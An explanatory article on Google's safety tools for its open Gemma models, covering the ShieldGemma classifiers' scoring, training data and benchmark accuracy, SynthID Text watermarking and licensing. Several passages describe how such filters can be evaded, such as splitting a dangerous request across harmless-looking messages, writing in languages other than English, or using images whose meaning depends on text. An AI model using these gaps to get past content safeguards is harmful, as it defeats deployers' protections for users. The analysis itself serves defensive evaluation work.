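# ShieldGemma, SynthID Text and the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit: Google's safety tools for users of its open Gemma models

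## What did Google release alongside Gemma, and why?

Gemma is a family of generative AI models that Google and its research laboratory, Google DeepMind, have published since February 2024. The models write text and computer code, answer questions and, in newer versions, take in images. They share research and technology with Gemini, Google's main commercial line. Unlike Gemini, which runs on Google's servers, Gemma has open weights. Google publishes the numerical parameters that make up each trained model, and anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and alter it. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports that Gemma models have been downloaded more than a billion times.

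Google has released safety tools alongside Gemma for people who build on the models. ShieldGemma is a series of models that check text or images for harmful content. SynthID Text puts a hidden statistical mark into generated text that software can later detect. The Responsible Generative AI Toolkit is a website where Google provides guidance and software, including ShieldGemma and SynthID Text. Developers can run Gemma with all, some or none of these tools.

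### One chatbot, two ways to run it

Suppose a developer wants to build a homework chatbot for schoolchildren and picks Gemma 4, the current generation according to Google DeepMind's documentation site for the family, *Google Gemma Open Models*. The developer can use the model on Google's servers, in which case the chatbot sends each child's question to Google through an API, a channel by which one program calls another, and Google returns the answer. Used this way, Gemma 4 works as a hosted model, one that users can reach only through the servers of the company that made it. The developer can also download the weights and run the model on a rented machine or a computer in the school. The children's questions then no longer pass through Google, and Google may not know that the chatbot exists.

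Whoever runs Gemma in a product is its deployer, whether they download the weights or call the model through Google's API, but the rules differ. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked what users of Gemma 4 were allowed to build. The reply was that Google's API terms and prohibited use policy applied, because Dawid_M called the model through the API and had not downloaded the weights.

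A company that hosts a model has several powers over its use that a publisher of weights lacks. The host can filter every request and answer. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* list "safety features to block harmful content" as part of the hosted service. The host can also monitor traffic for abuse and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Finally, it can fix or withdraw the model for everyone at once. When Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash in October 2026, it automatically redirected developers' requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

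Protections that operate while a model is in use are called deployment safeguards. A downloaded copy has them only if the deployer installs them. If Google found a serious flaw in Gemma 4, it could publish a corrected version, but the old copies would keep running until their owners chose to replace them.

### What classifiers and watermarks do

A safety classifier is a model that checks whether a prompt, an answer or an image breaks a stated policy, such as a ban on instructions for making weapons. ShieldGemma outputs the probability that an item breaks the policy. The deployer picks a threshold, and the software treats any item that scores above it as a violation.

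Every threshold produces some mistakes. For example, if the homework chatbot receives 1,000 messages, of which 50 break the policy, the classifier might sort them as follows.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful messages | 40 | 10 |
| 950 harmless messages | 38 | 912 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches (40 of 50, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags (38 of 950, or 4%). Precision is the share of flags that are right (40 of 78, or about 51%). Almost half of the flags are wrong despite the 4% false positive rate, because harmless messages are so much more common than harmful ones. If only 5 of the 1,000 messages were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give 4 correct flags and about 40 wrong ones, a precision of 9%.

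Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful messages. The classifier might now flag 30 of the original 50 harmful messages and 10 harmless ones, which raises precision to 75% and lowers recall to 60%. A children's service might accept many false alarms to catch more of the harmful messages, but a tool for crime novelists probably would not. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the paper on the image version, argues for an adjustable threshold for this reason and criticises earlier classifiers that return only "safe" or "unsafe".

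SynthID Text adds a watermark that helps identify where a text came from, but doesn't indicate whether the text is harmful. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. SynthID Text uses a secret watermarking key to nudge these draws. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) explains that this creates a pattern that readers do not notice but a detector can look for. The detector uses the key to score a text, then compares the score with a threshold. A false positive means that it mistakes a person's own writing for a machine's, which could be serious for a student accused of cheating.

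### The releases, 2024 to 2026

Google released the first Gemma models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters (2B and 7B), on 21 February 2024, according to its *Gemma releases*. It released the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with them. Google's launch announcement, *Gemma*, lists three parts of the toolkit: a method for building safety classifiers from a small number of examples, a tool for investigating a model's behaviour, and written guidance based on Google's own experience. Developers had to build the classifiers themselves. Google released the model weights under its own terms of use, which allowed organisations of any size to use them commercially.

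Google made two more announcements on 14 May 2024. *Introducing PaliGemma, Gemma 2, and an Upgraded Responsible AI Toolkit* (Warkentin, Zhai and Peran, 2024) introduced the LLM Comparator, an open-source program that shows two models' answers side by side. The same day, Google DeepMind announced that it was bringing text watermarking to the Gemini app and planned to make the technique open source that summer. Google turned the watermark on for Gemini app users, but developers working with Gemma had to wait until October and then add it themselves.

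Google released ShieldGemma, a set of classifiers, on 31 July 2024. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with the 2B version of Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope, a tool for studying the models' inner workings. Google had already released the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 in June. ShieldGemma came in the same three sizes. Google suggested the smallest for checking messages as they arrive and the larger two for work where delay matters less. All three cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content.

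Google made SynthID Text open source on 23 October 2024, through the toolkit and through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code. *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM* (Mullins, 2024) announced that Google was now offering the toolkit's new features for use with any language model, including those of its competitors.

Google released ShieldGemma 2 on 12 March 2025, the same day as Gemma 3. Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins (2025) presented it in *Safer and Multimodal* as a 4B model that checks images for sexually explicit content, dangerous content and violence. Google's documentation page, *ShieldGemma*, lists the first version for text and the second for images, so ShieldGemma 2 does not replace the original. Kurniawan and colleagues also hoped to offer ShieldGemma 2 in smaller sizes and for more kinds of harm.

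Google broke this pattern with Gemma 4, released on 2 April 2026, by announcing no new safety classifier or watermark in the main launch post, *Gemma 4*. The post's short passage on trust and safety covers infrastructure security, for which Google applies the same protocols as to its proprietary models. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented a mid-sized version for laptops in June, and *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) reported in early December on a specialised model that predicts how cells react to drugs. Google DeepMind's page for the whole Gemma family still lists only one classifier for content that breaks policy.

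A developer who builds on Gemma 4 and wants ShieldGemma to check its text has to use a classifier that Google built from Gemma 2 and released in July 2024. Some Gemma 4 models also accept spoken audio, which neither version of ShieldGemma can take as input. These models answer in text, though, so a deployer can still check their answers.

### What Google says the tools are for

Google has described the tools' purpose in much the same way throughout. In its first announcement, it said it released the toolkit to help developers and researchers "prioritize building safe and responsible AI applications". The toolkit's home page, *Responsible Generative AI Toolkit*, divides that work into four stages: deciding what an application should and should not produce, adjusting the model to fit, testing it, and protecting it with safeguards. ShieldGemma and SynthID Text belong to the last stage.

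Google is fairly modest about both ShieldGemma and SynthID. It describes ShieldGemma as "part of a larger implementation" and also publishes the classifier's weights, so that developers can adapt it by fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Google DeepMind says SynthID "isn't a silver bullet", and did not build it to stop determined attackers directly. Both tools are meant for people who already want their product to be safe, and Google does not present either as a way to restrain developers who don't.

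Google does most of its share of the safety work before release, when it filters the training data, trains the models to behave acceptably and tests them. Google DeepMind reports in its model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, that Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini and produced "minimal policy violations". It ran those tests without safety filters, which is the right way to test a model that many people will run without them.

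Once Gemma has been downloaded, whoever deploys it is responsible for the remaining safety work. In the same card, Google encourages developers "to exercise caution and implement appropriate content safety safeguards" for their product and refers them to the toolkit for guidance on responsible use. Nanda and colleagues were franker about the burden, writing that responsible deployment of open models "requires significant effort from developers and researchers". Kurniawan and colleagues say it takes "a whole community effort", which leaves unclear who must act when part of the community does nothing.

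In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google makes one promise about the period after release, which is to keep "monitoring downstream model usage". Google cannot see the prompts people type into private copies, so for downloaded models it can only monitor outside evidence such as download counts, altered versions that people post publicly, and complaints.

The licences divide responsibility between Google and developers more explicitly. For models before Gemma 4, Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* make users and their customers "solely responsible for Outputs". The terms forbid a list of uses, and anyone who redistributes a model must pass on the restrictions. Google reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the terms, "remotely or otherwise", and can end the agreement with a user in breach, who must then delete every copy. These rights could matter against an identifiable company, but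 they give Google no technical means of controlling a model on someone else's computer. The terms do not require developers to install a classifier or a watermark.

Google gave up most of these contractual rights with Gemma 4, which it released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on Google's open-source blog, gives the reasons as autonomy, control and clarity for developers, who could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". This benefits a hospital or a ministry that wants to keep its data in-house and be certain of its legal position. But Google can no longer invoke its own list of prohibited uses against someone who misuses a downloaded Gemma 4.

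ShieldGemma did not move to the new licence. Developers must still accept Google's older terms before downloading the text classifier, *shieldgemma-2b*, or the image classifier, *shieldgemma-2-4b-it*, and Google's *ShieldGemma model card* confirms that the prohibited use policies apply. Developers can therefore use Gemma 4 under very light conditions, but must accept stricter ones to add Google's safety filter.

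## How do the ShieldGemma classifiers reach a verdict?

ShieldGemma 1, the text version, is a language model much like the one it will check. It is Gemma 2 with further training, and it still works by predicting the next token. Google made it into a classifier by having it answer a question that allows only "Yes" or "No" as the first word. Software turns the probabilities the model assigns to those two words into a score.

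### One prompt, step by step

Google's sample code for the 2B model checks the request "Create 20 paraphrases of I hate you" against the harassment policy. The code places the request inside a longer prompt, which opens with an instruction to act as a policy expert and decide whether a user's prompt breaks the rules. The request comes next, between markers for the start and end of the user's turn. The policy follows, prohibiting "malicious, intimidating, bullying, or abusive content targeting another individual", with physical threats as one example. The prompt ends with the question of whether the request violates this policy.

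Those last lines also include an instruction to explain the answer step by step after the "Yes" or "No". In normal use the deployer gets only a number, because the software uses the probabilities for the first word and stops before the model writes an explanation. The explanation would come too late to affect the verdict anyway.

In its paper on the text version, Google gives this formula for the number:

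score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL(Yes) is the log likelihood of "Yes", the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that word. The exponential function exp undoes the logarithm, so exp(LL(Yes)) is the probability of "Yes". The temperature T and α are settings that control how cautious the scores are. With T = 1 and α = 0, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

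Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.3, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over other tokens. The table shows the score under three settings and the verdict at two thresholds.

| Settings | Calculation | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, α = 0 | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) | 0.667 | Violation | No violation |
| T = 1, α = 0.1 | (0.6 + 0.1) / (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2) | 0.636 | Violation | No violation |
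| T = 2, α = 0 | 0.775 / (0.775 + 0.548) | 0.586 | Violation | No violation |

Raising the temperature pulls scores towards 0.5. At T = 2 the formula uses the square roots of the two probabilities, so 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.775 and 0.548, which are proportionally closer together. As long as α is 0, this changes the scores but not how the prompts rank.

Raising α also pulls scores towards 0.5, most strongly when "Yes" and "No" both have low probabilities. If "Yes" had a probability of only 0.06 and "No" 0.03, the score at α = 0 would be 0.667, because "Yes" is still twice as likely. At α = 0.1 it would fall to 0.552. This correction is sensible because the two probabilities provide little evidence either way when the model assigns most of the probability to other words.

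Google used T = 1 and α = 0 for its published tests, and its sample code does the same calculation. For the request about "I hate you", the code prints a score of 0.731, which means the model assigned "Yes" about 2.7 times the probability of "No".

### Who sets the threshold?

The same model output leads a deployer with a threshold of 0.5 to block the prompt in the table and one with a threshold of 0.7 to allow it. A songwriting app might well want to allow 20 ways of saying "I hate you", which would require a threshold above 0.731.

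A threshold chosen for one system gives the same verdicts in another only if both use the same T and α. At a threshold of 0.6, for example, the prompt in the table counts as a violation when T = 1 but not when T = 2. A threshold of exactly 0.5 is the exception, because the verdict then depends only on which of the two words is more likely, and neither T nor α can change that.

Many developers will get their threshold from whoever packaged the model. The software company Mozilla.ai includes ShieldGemma 1 in a library of safety filters, and its documentation gives a default threshold of 0.5, which developers can raise or lower. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, describes a version that replies with just "Yes" or "No". This is simple to use, but it gives no score, so developers can't adjust the threshold.

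The score measures how much probability the model gives one word relative to another, so a score of 0.667 does not mean there is a two in three chance that a prompt is harmful. The share of prompts at that score that are harmful depends on what people send to the product. To find that share, a deployer needs people to judge a sample of prompts that scored about 0.667.

### One policy at a time

Each score covers one policy. A Hugging Face user, gaussfer, reported in *Check for all the policies at once* that putting all the policies into a single prompt did not work. Google replied that the longer prompt can make the model much less accurate, and that developers should check the policies one after another. The training probably contributes too, because Google used a separate policy definition for each type of harm, so a prompt with four policies differs from the examples the model learned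 from.

Checking a message against four policies takes four runs of the model. If the deployer also checks the chatbot's answer, one exchange takes eight. The 2B, 9B and 27B versions take the same prompts and return the same kind of score, but the larger versions need more memory and computing time for each of these runs.

The deployer must then combine the scores. When Google needed a single verdict for its tests, it took the highest score across all the harms. A message that scored 0.08, 0.12, 0.31 and 0.667 on four policies would get an overall score of 0.667. This method catches a message that breaks any one policy, but it also gives a harmless message several chances to be wrongly flagged. If each of four policies had a false positive rate of 4% and the errors were independent, about 15% of harmless messages would be flagged under at least one policy.

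### Checking a prompt and checking an answer

ShieldGemma 1 can check the user's prompt, the chatbot's answer, or both. The policies for prompts and answers differ slightly. A prompt must not "contain or seek generation of" harmful content, so the policy covers a polite request for bomb instructions as well as an abusive message. Google also intends it to cover innocent-looking prompts written to manipulate the chatbot into a harmful reply. For answers, the policy forbids only generating harmful content, and ShieldGemma still receives the user's prompt as context.

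The two checks can give different verdicts on the same exchange. If a pupil asks the homework chatbot how to build a pipe bomb and the chatbot refuses, the question breaks the policy on dangerous content but the answer does not. Ollama's documentation gives an example of the opposite case, in which a user asks how to adopt a llama and the chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo. ShieldGemma marks that answer as a violation, but a filter that checks only the question would not catch it.

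Mozilla.ai's software checks only prompts, so it would not catch the advice about the llama. To check answers with ShieldGemma, a developer needs other software or a little extra code.

Google has published two different layouts for ShieldGemma's prompt. The paper's template puts the policy between the user's prompt and the chatbot's answer, while Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma lists the answer before the policy. The same page says the prompt must follow a specific pattern for the best performance, so it would be worth trying both layouts on a set of labelled examples.

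### Six kinds of harm, four of them tested

Google trained ShieldGemma 1 on six kinds of harm but reports separate results for only four.

| Kind of harm | What the policy covers | Separate results |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit information | Graphic descriptions of sex and content meant to arouse, but not sex education or medical terms | Yes |
| Hate speech | Slurs, dehumanising language and calls for discrimination or violence against protected groups | Yes |
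| Dangerous content | Content that harms the user or others, such as help with explosives or suicide | Yes |
| Harassment | Threats, bullying and abuse of another person, including mockery of victims of violence | Yes |
| Violence | Shocking or gratuitous violence, such as gore with no medical or educational purpose | No |
| Obscenity and profanity | Swearing and other vulgar language | No |

Google generated its synthetic examples for four kinds of harm, and examples of the other two, violence and obscenity, were mostly a by-product. Among the 4,500 examples that Google set aside for testing, human raters found 895 of hate speech, 383 of dangerous content, 360 of sexual content and 239 of harassment, but only 70 of violence and 40 of obscenity. A deployer can still write a policy against swearing into the prompt, but has little evidence of how well the model will apply it.

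Google warns on the model page that ShieldGemma is "highly sensitive" to how the user describes the safety principles, yet that page has two versions of the rule on hate speech. The sample prompt names eight characteristics, including race, religion and caste. The full guideline further down adds age, veteran status and gender identity, and explicitly allows positive references to protected groups. The same message could get a different score depending on which version the developer copies.

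At first, the paper and the model card gave only the hate speech rule in the form used in prompts, as AmenRa pointed out in another Hugging Face thread, *Policy rules definition*. Google then added the other three rules to the model cards. Before that, developers had to adapt the paper's general definitions themselves, even though small differences in wording strongly affect the model's output.

### How Google made the training examples

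To learn the policies, the model needed example prompts and answers labeled by whether they break a rule. Real conversations are a poor source because few contain anything harmful and using them raises privacy problems. Google therefore had language models, mainly Gemini, write most of the examples.

Google borrowed the method from *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023), which introduced it for testing new AI products before launch. A developer first lists the harms, places and kinds of text that matter for the product. A language model then combines items from the lists into requests that a malicious user might make. One such request is for a textbook chapter on how to get away with illegal logging in Papua New Guinea.

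Google limited its own version to English and to the four main harms. Language models produced topics and subtopics for each harm, with reasons a topic could be harmful, and a list of uses such as emails, tweets and FAQs. The models used these to write 50,000 prompts. For another 50,000 examples, a second model added an answer, which it was sometimes told to make harmful and sometimes to keep harmless. This gave 100,000 synthetic examples in total.

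Not all of the generated prompts came out as intended. Google's example combines the topic "chef", the subtopic "stereotype", a report format, the United Kingdom and hate speech. In the resulting prompt, a restaurant worker asks for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. The request is rude, but it isn't hate speech under Google's policy because chefs are not a protected group. Google therefore did not assume that a prompt intended as hate speech actually was, and left the final label to human raters.

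Synthetic data can also be lopsided, because a language model given a long list of options may not use them evenly. Radharapu and colleagues examined 120 prompts from their demonstration and judged 92.5% of them good enough for testing. But in the full set of 3,269 prompts, five places, including Micronesia, accounted for 53.4% of the regions mentioned.

Google tried to correct for this by adding 20,000 more examples. It showed batches of existing examples to a language model and asked how to improve them, then had a model write new ones that followed the suggestions. Half of the new examples were meant to add variety in meaning and sentence structure, and half to be harder to classify.

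Google took the last 14,000 examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public 2022 dataset of conversations between people and an AI assistant. It kept only the user's first message from half of the conversations, and both the first message and the reply from the other half. This brought the total to 134,000 examples.

### From 134,000 examples to 10,500

Having people label all of these examples would have been slow and expensive, and many were near-duplicates or so obvious that the model would have learned little from them. Google cut the collection to 15,000 using Cluster-Margin, a method from *Batch Active Learning at Scale* (Citovsky, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2021) that selects examples whose classification is uncertain and that differ from each other.

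Google used BERT, an older language model, to convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped texts with similar numbers into clusters. It then used the first generation of Gemma to estimate the probability that each text broke a policy, and measured the margin between that estimate and 0.5. An estimate of 0.55, which is close to a guess, has a margin of 0.05, while an estimate of 0.98 has a margin of 0.48. Google mostly kept texts with small margins, but it also kept 10% of those with large margins, in case some of those estimates were wrong.

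The final step was to take one example from each cluster in turn, starting with the smallest. Suppose three clusters contain 2, 5 and 40 uncertain examples and there is room for 12. The method takes every example from the first two clusters and 5 from the third. A random draw would take about 10 of the 12 from the largest cluster and might miss the smallest.

Citovsky and colleagues tested the method on almost 10 million images. In their best result, it matched the accuracy of the next best method with 40% as many labels. Google's paper includes no comparison with random selection for ShieldGemma, so it is hard to know how much the method helped there. The examples are harder than ordinary traffic because Google removed most of the easy ones.

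Three human raters then labelled each of the 15,000 examples, and the majority vote set the final label. When they judged a chatbot's answer, the raters also saw the user's prompt. Google used 10,500 examples for training and kept 4,500 for testing. It chose 10,500 to match the size of the training set for the first version of Llama Guard, Meta's competing classifier.

Google also added altered copies of examples to the training set, to stop the model from treating the mere mention of a group as a sign of harm. A language model replaced words that refer to gender, race, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation with others of the same type. For example, a sentence about a Japanese neighbour might become one about a Brazilian neighbour. People removed the swaps that did not work, and the remaining copies kept the label of the original.

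The method assumes that a sentence is equally harmful whichever group it mentions. That is often true, but some stereotypes are insulting only when applied to particular groups, so the human check matters. Google says that verdicts may still change when one group replaces another, which it attributes to biases in the underlying model's training data.

Google trained each of the three sizes of Gemma 2 separately, for only 4,000 steps of 16 examples each. That is 64,000 examples per model, or about six passes through the original 10,500.

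### What the text classifier handles badly

The most practical limit is language. Google describes ShieldGemma 1 as an English model and generated its synthetic training data only in English. If pupils write to the homework chatbot in Spanish, a low score is weak evidence that their messages are safe.

Google also warns that the model may be "overly conservative" and flag text that breaks no policy. When the classifier checks a chatbot's answers, it might block a useful history lesson about a massacre because the lesson describes violence against an ethnic group. A deployer can reduce such mistakes by raising the threshold.

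Another weak point is implicit harm, where a phrase is offensive only to people who know the cultural background. Google says that language models may not fully grasp such harm. Raising the threshold doesn't help, and lowering it helps only if the model assigns the phrase at least some probability of being harmful. Google also says that ShieldGemma "might perform unpredictably" on ambiguous and subtle language in general.

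Long conversations could also be a problem for the text model, although Google does not list them among its limits. The standard prompt has room for one user message and one answer, and Google cut the HH-RLHF conversations down to their first message or first exchange. Someone who spreads a dangerous request over several harmless-looking messages could get past a filter that checks each message alone. A deployer could paste the whole conversation into the prompt, but the model has had little or no training on such input.

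ShieldGemma is unsuitable as a chatbot. It can write text in response to any prompt, but Google warns that the text may be unsafe because Google gave the model no additional safety training for conversation. Deployers should read the score and keep users from talking to the model directly.

### ShieldGemma 2: the same question about a picture

ShieldGemma 2, which Google built from Gemma 3, takes an image and a written policy and classifies whether the image breaks the policy. It calculates its score with the same formula. Google recommends it for checking images that users send to a model or that an image generator has produced.

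The image classifier comes with three policies. The first covers explicit sexual acts, including pornography and depictions of rape. The second covers images that encourage or help with dangerous activities, such as building explosives. The third covers gratuitous violence, such as extreme gore or cruelty to animals. Unlike the text classifier, it comes with no policy on hate speech or harassment.

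According to Hugging Face's documentation for the model, developers can also add their own policies, or replace one of Google's by giving the new version the same name. The software then pairs every image with every policy, so 20 images and three policies make 60 prompts. Because each image stays the same across policies, Google recommends storing the model's computation for the shared part of the prompt and reusing it.

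A school could use this to keep pictures of alcohol out of its chatbot. But according to *ShieldGemma 2*, Google fine-tuned the model only on its own three policies. The prompt tells the model to follow the exact words of the policy without adding any interpretation, so much depends on how well the school writes its rule. As with the text version, Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card* warns that the model is highly sensitive to wording.

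### Training on generated and real images

Google generated about 10,000 images for each of the three policies. It first had software draw up branching lists of topics, settings, regions, groups of people and artistic styles, then combined items from the lists into descriptions. Google's Imagen models turned the descriptions into images. Combining terrorism, Africa and Pointillism, for example, led to a painting of a man firing an assault rifle into a market in Marrakech.

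Another 120,000 images came from WebLI, a collection of about 10 billion captioned web images. Google ran a text classifier over the captions of a large random sample, kept the images whose captions scored above 0.1 for at least one type of harm, and picked the 120,000 at random from those. The low threshold brought in many borderline and harmless pictures, which a classifier also needs in its training data. It did not help find violent photographs with bland captions, because the filter used only the captions. Google also removed child sexual abuse material from the training data.

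Gemini 2 Flash produced the labels for ShieldGemma 2, whereas the text version had relied on three human raters. Google gave Gemini the policies and a few solved examples, and had it break each decision into smaller questions. This is much cheaper than human labelling, and it lets Google add a policy quickly. But ShieldGemma 2 learns Gemini's reading of each policy, including any mistakes Gemini makes consistently.

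Google also searched for image descriptions that ShieldGemma 1, a text classifier, misclassified, using a much larger Gemini-based model as the standard. Some were harmless descriptions that it flagged, and others were harmful ones that it missed. Google then generated images from these descriptions and added them to the training data. The extra images improved Google's results on dangerous content and violence, even though a description that a text classifier gets wrong does not necessarily produce an image that an image classifier gets wrong.

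For half of the training examples, the model had to answer only "Yes" or "No". For the other half, it also had to give a short reason, which Google hoped would improve its judgement. Deployers who use the standard score do not see these reasons.

### What the image classifier cannot see

ShieldGemma 2 is not designed for pictures whose meaning depends on text inside them, such as an otherwise harmless photograph of a school playground with a threat written across it. A deployer could extract the text and send it to ShieldGemma 1. This would catch an explicit threat, but not a caption such as "see you all on Monday", which is alarming only over certain pictures.

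Conversations that mix images and text have the same problem. ShieldGemma 2 classifies one image at a time and cannot follow a whole conversation. If a pupil sends a photo of cleaning products and then asks which two would make the most poisonous gas, ShieldGemma 2 checks only the photo, which just shows some bottles. ShieldGemma 1 can check the question but cannot process the photo.

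## How accurate is ShieldGemma in Google's tests and in other people's?

In Google's own tests from 2024, ShieldGemma 1 scored higher than Meta's Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and GPT-4. In tests that other groups have published since, it usually ranks near the bottom, though several of these later papers repeat the same numbers. Part of the gap comes from how the testers set ShieldGemma up, but some of it looks like real weakness.

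Most of the results are F1 or AU-PRC scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, so it is low if either is low. A filter with a precision of 51% and a recall of 80% has an F1 of about 62%. AU-PRC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall across all thresholds. A perfect classifier has an AU-PRC of 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the share of harmful items in the test. Many papers multiply both measures by 100, so a difference of 0.01 is one point.

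### Google's text results from 2024

Google used two public datasets. OpenAI Moderation contains 1,680 pieces of web text labeled for eight kinds of harm, and ToxicChat contains about 10,000 prompts, each labeled toxic or not. The table shows Google's reported results, with F1 first and AU-PRC second.

| Classifier | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.812 / 0.887 | 0.704 / 0.778 |
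| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.821 / 0.907 | 0.694 / 0.782 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.805 / 0.886 | 0.729 / 0.811 |
| Llama Guard 1 (7B) | 0.758 / 0.847 | 0.616 / 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.790 / 0.856 | 0.254 / 0.588 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.721 / none | 0.708 / none |
| GPT-4 | 0.705 / none | 0.683 / none |

Google advertised a lead over Llama Guard of "+10.8% AU-PRC", which is a difference in percentage points. The 9B model averages 0.8445 on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and Llama Guard 1 averages 0.7365, so the relative lead is 14.7%. Most of the lead comes from ToxicChat, where the 9B model is 15.6 points ahead, compared with 6 points on OpenAI Moderation.

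The advertised 4.3% lead over WildGuard, a classifier from the research institute Ai2, is also a difference in points, in this case F1 points. The comparison favours ShieldGemma, because Google reported its F1 at whichever threshold worked best on each dataset, while WildGuard returns only a label and has no threshold to adjust. A deployer can find the best threshold only with a set of labelled examples. Even with this advantage, the 2B and 9B models scored slightly below WildGuard on ToxicChat, so Google's statement that all its models outperform all the others is true of the averages but not of every dataset.

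Model size made little difference to accuracy. Google reports that, on average, the 9B model scored 1.2 points higher in AU-PRC than the 2B model, and the 27B model scored 1.7 points higher, despite having more than 13 times as many parameters. On prompts held out from Google's own data, the 27B model scored slightly lower than the 2B model (0.883 against 0.887). On these results, few deployers would have had reason to use the largest version.

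The 9B model also clearly outperformed GPT-4 on Google's own test examples, with an AU-PRC of 0.894 against 0.847 on prompts and 0.817 against 0.749 on answers. Google acknowledges that this comparison disadvantages GPT-4, because ShieldGemma was trained on similar data and GPT-4 was not.

### The image results, and what relabelling does

To test ShieldGemma 2, Google generated about 500 images for each of the three policies. It compared the classifier with LlavaGuard (a 7-billion-parameter image classifier), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the ordinary Gemma 3 model it had built ShieldGemma 2 from. These are the F1 scores from *ShieldGemma 2*, out of 100.

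| Classifier | Sexual content | Dangerous content | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 88.6 | 93.7 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82.5 | 84.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.3 | 91.0 | 57.3 |
| LlavaGuard, given Google's policy | 80.0 | 85.8 | 57.0 |
| LlavaGuard, given its own policy | 63.0 | 80.3 | 53.8 |

With its special training, ShieldGemma 2 scored between 5 and 10 points higher than plain Gemma 3. GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard caught every violent image but flagged so many harmless ones that only about 40% of their flags were right. ShieldGemma 2 caught 90% of the violent images, and 80% of its flags were right.

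LlavaGuard's two rows show the same model tested on the same pictures, once with its own policy and once with Google's. Google's policy raised its F1 on sexual content by 17 points, because Google had used that policy to label the pictures. Much of the measured accuracy in these tests therefore reflects agreement with whoever wrote the labels.

The same problem affects Google's test on UnsafeBench, a public dataset with labels for 11 kinds of unsafe image. Google kept the 603 test images closest to its own three policies and relabelled them under those policies. This changed many of the labels from unsafe to safe.

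Suppose a dataset has 100 images, of which 40 are unsafe under its original rules and only 10 of those are unsafe under Google's narrower ones. A classifier that follows the original rules perfectly flags 40 images and has an F1 of 100 under the original labels. After the images are relabelled under Google's rules, 30 of those flags are wrong, so the same classifier has a precision of 25% and an F1 of 40. Relabelling raises the F1 of a classifier that follows Google's rules perfectly from 40 to 100.

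Relabelling is a sensible way to test how well a classifier enforces Google's policies, but it penalises competitors built for broader rules, so the results are poor evidence of which classifier is better in general.

On the relabelled images, ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 of 64.2 for sexual content, higher than GPT-4o mini's 57.1 but far below the 88.6 that ShieldGemma 2 had on Google's generated images. For the other two policies, so few unsafe images remained that Google reported false positive rates instead. ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 4.1% of harmless images under the violence policy, against 37.5% for GPT-4o mini. Under the dangerous content policy it wrongly flagged 11.3%, more than GPT-4o mini (7.7%) or plain Gemma 3 (6.2%). Google adds that ShieldGemma 2 caught all the dangerous images and the other two models caught 80%, but there were so few of these images that one or two could account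 for much of the difference.

Google's French competitor Mistral AI has since tested ShieldGemma 2 as well. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) compares Mistral's new text and image classifier with ShieldGemma 2 and others on three image datasets, including 2,037 images from UnsafeBench. Shieldstral had the best average F1, 83.8. OmniGuard came second with 77.6, so ShieldGemma 2 averaged at most 77.6.

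### What other groups found for text

Most of the later numbers for the text version originated with Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes a rival classifier called Qwen3Guard. The team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares classifiers on seven sets of English prompts, and the table gives their F1 scores. Qwen3Guard can label an item "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode counts as safe.

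| Prompts | ShieldGemma 27B | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 80.5 | 72.1 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 72.9 | 70.8 | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Aegis | 69.0 | 89.4 | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 71.6 | 80.7 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 84.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 57.3 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 54.3 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 85.6 |
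| Average | 70.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The first two rows show the datasets that Google used, and ShieldGemma's scores there match Google's exactly. The 9B model's scores, 82.1 and 69.4, also match. Google's F1 scores depend on picking the best threshold for each dataset, so a fresh run would be unlikely to reproduce all four numbers to the last digit. The Qwen team almost certainly copied Google's scores, so the match doesn't independently confirm them.

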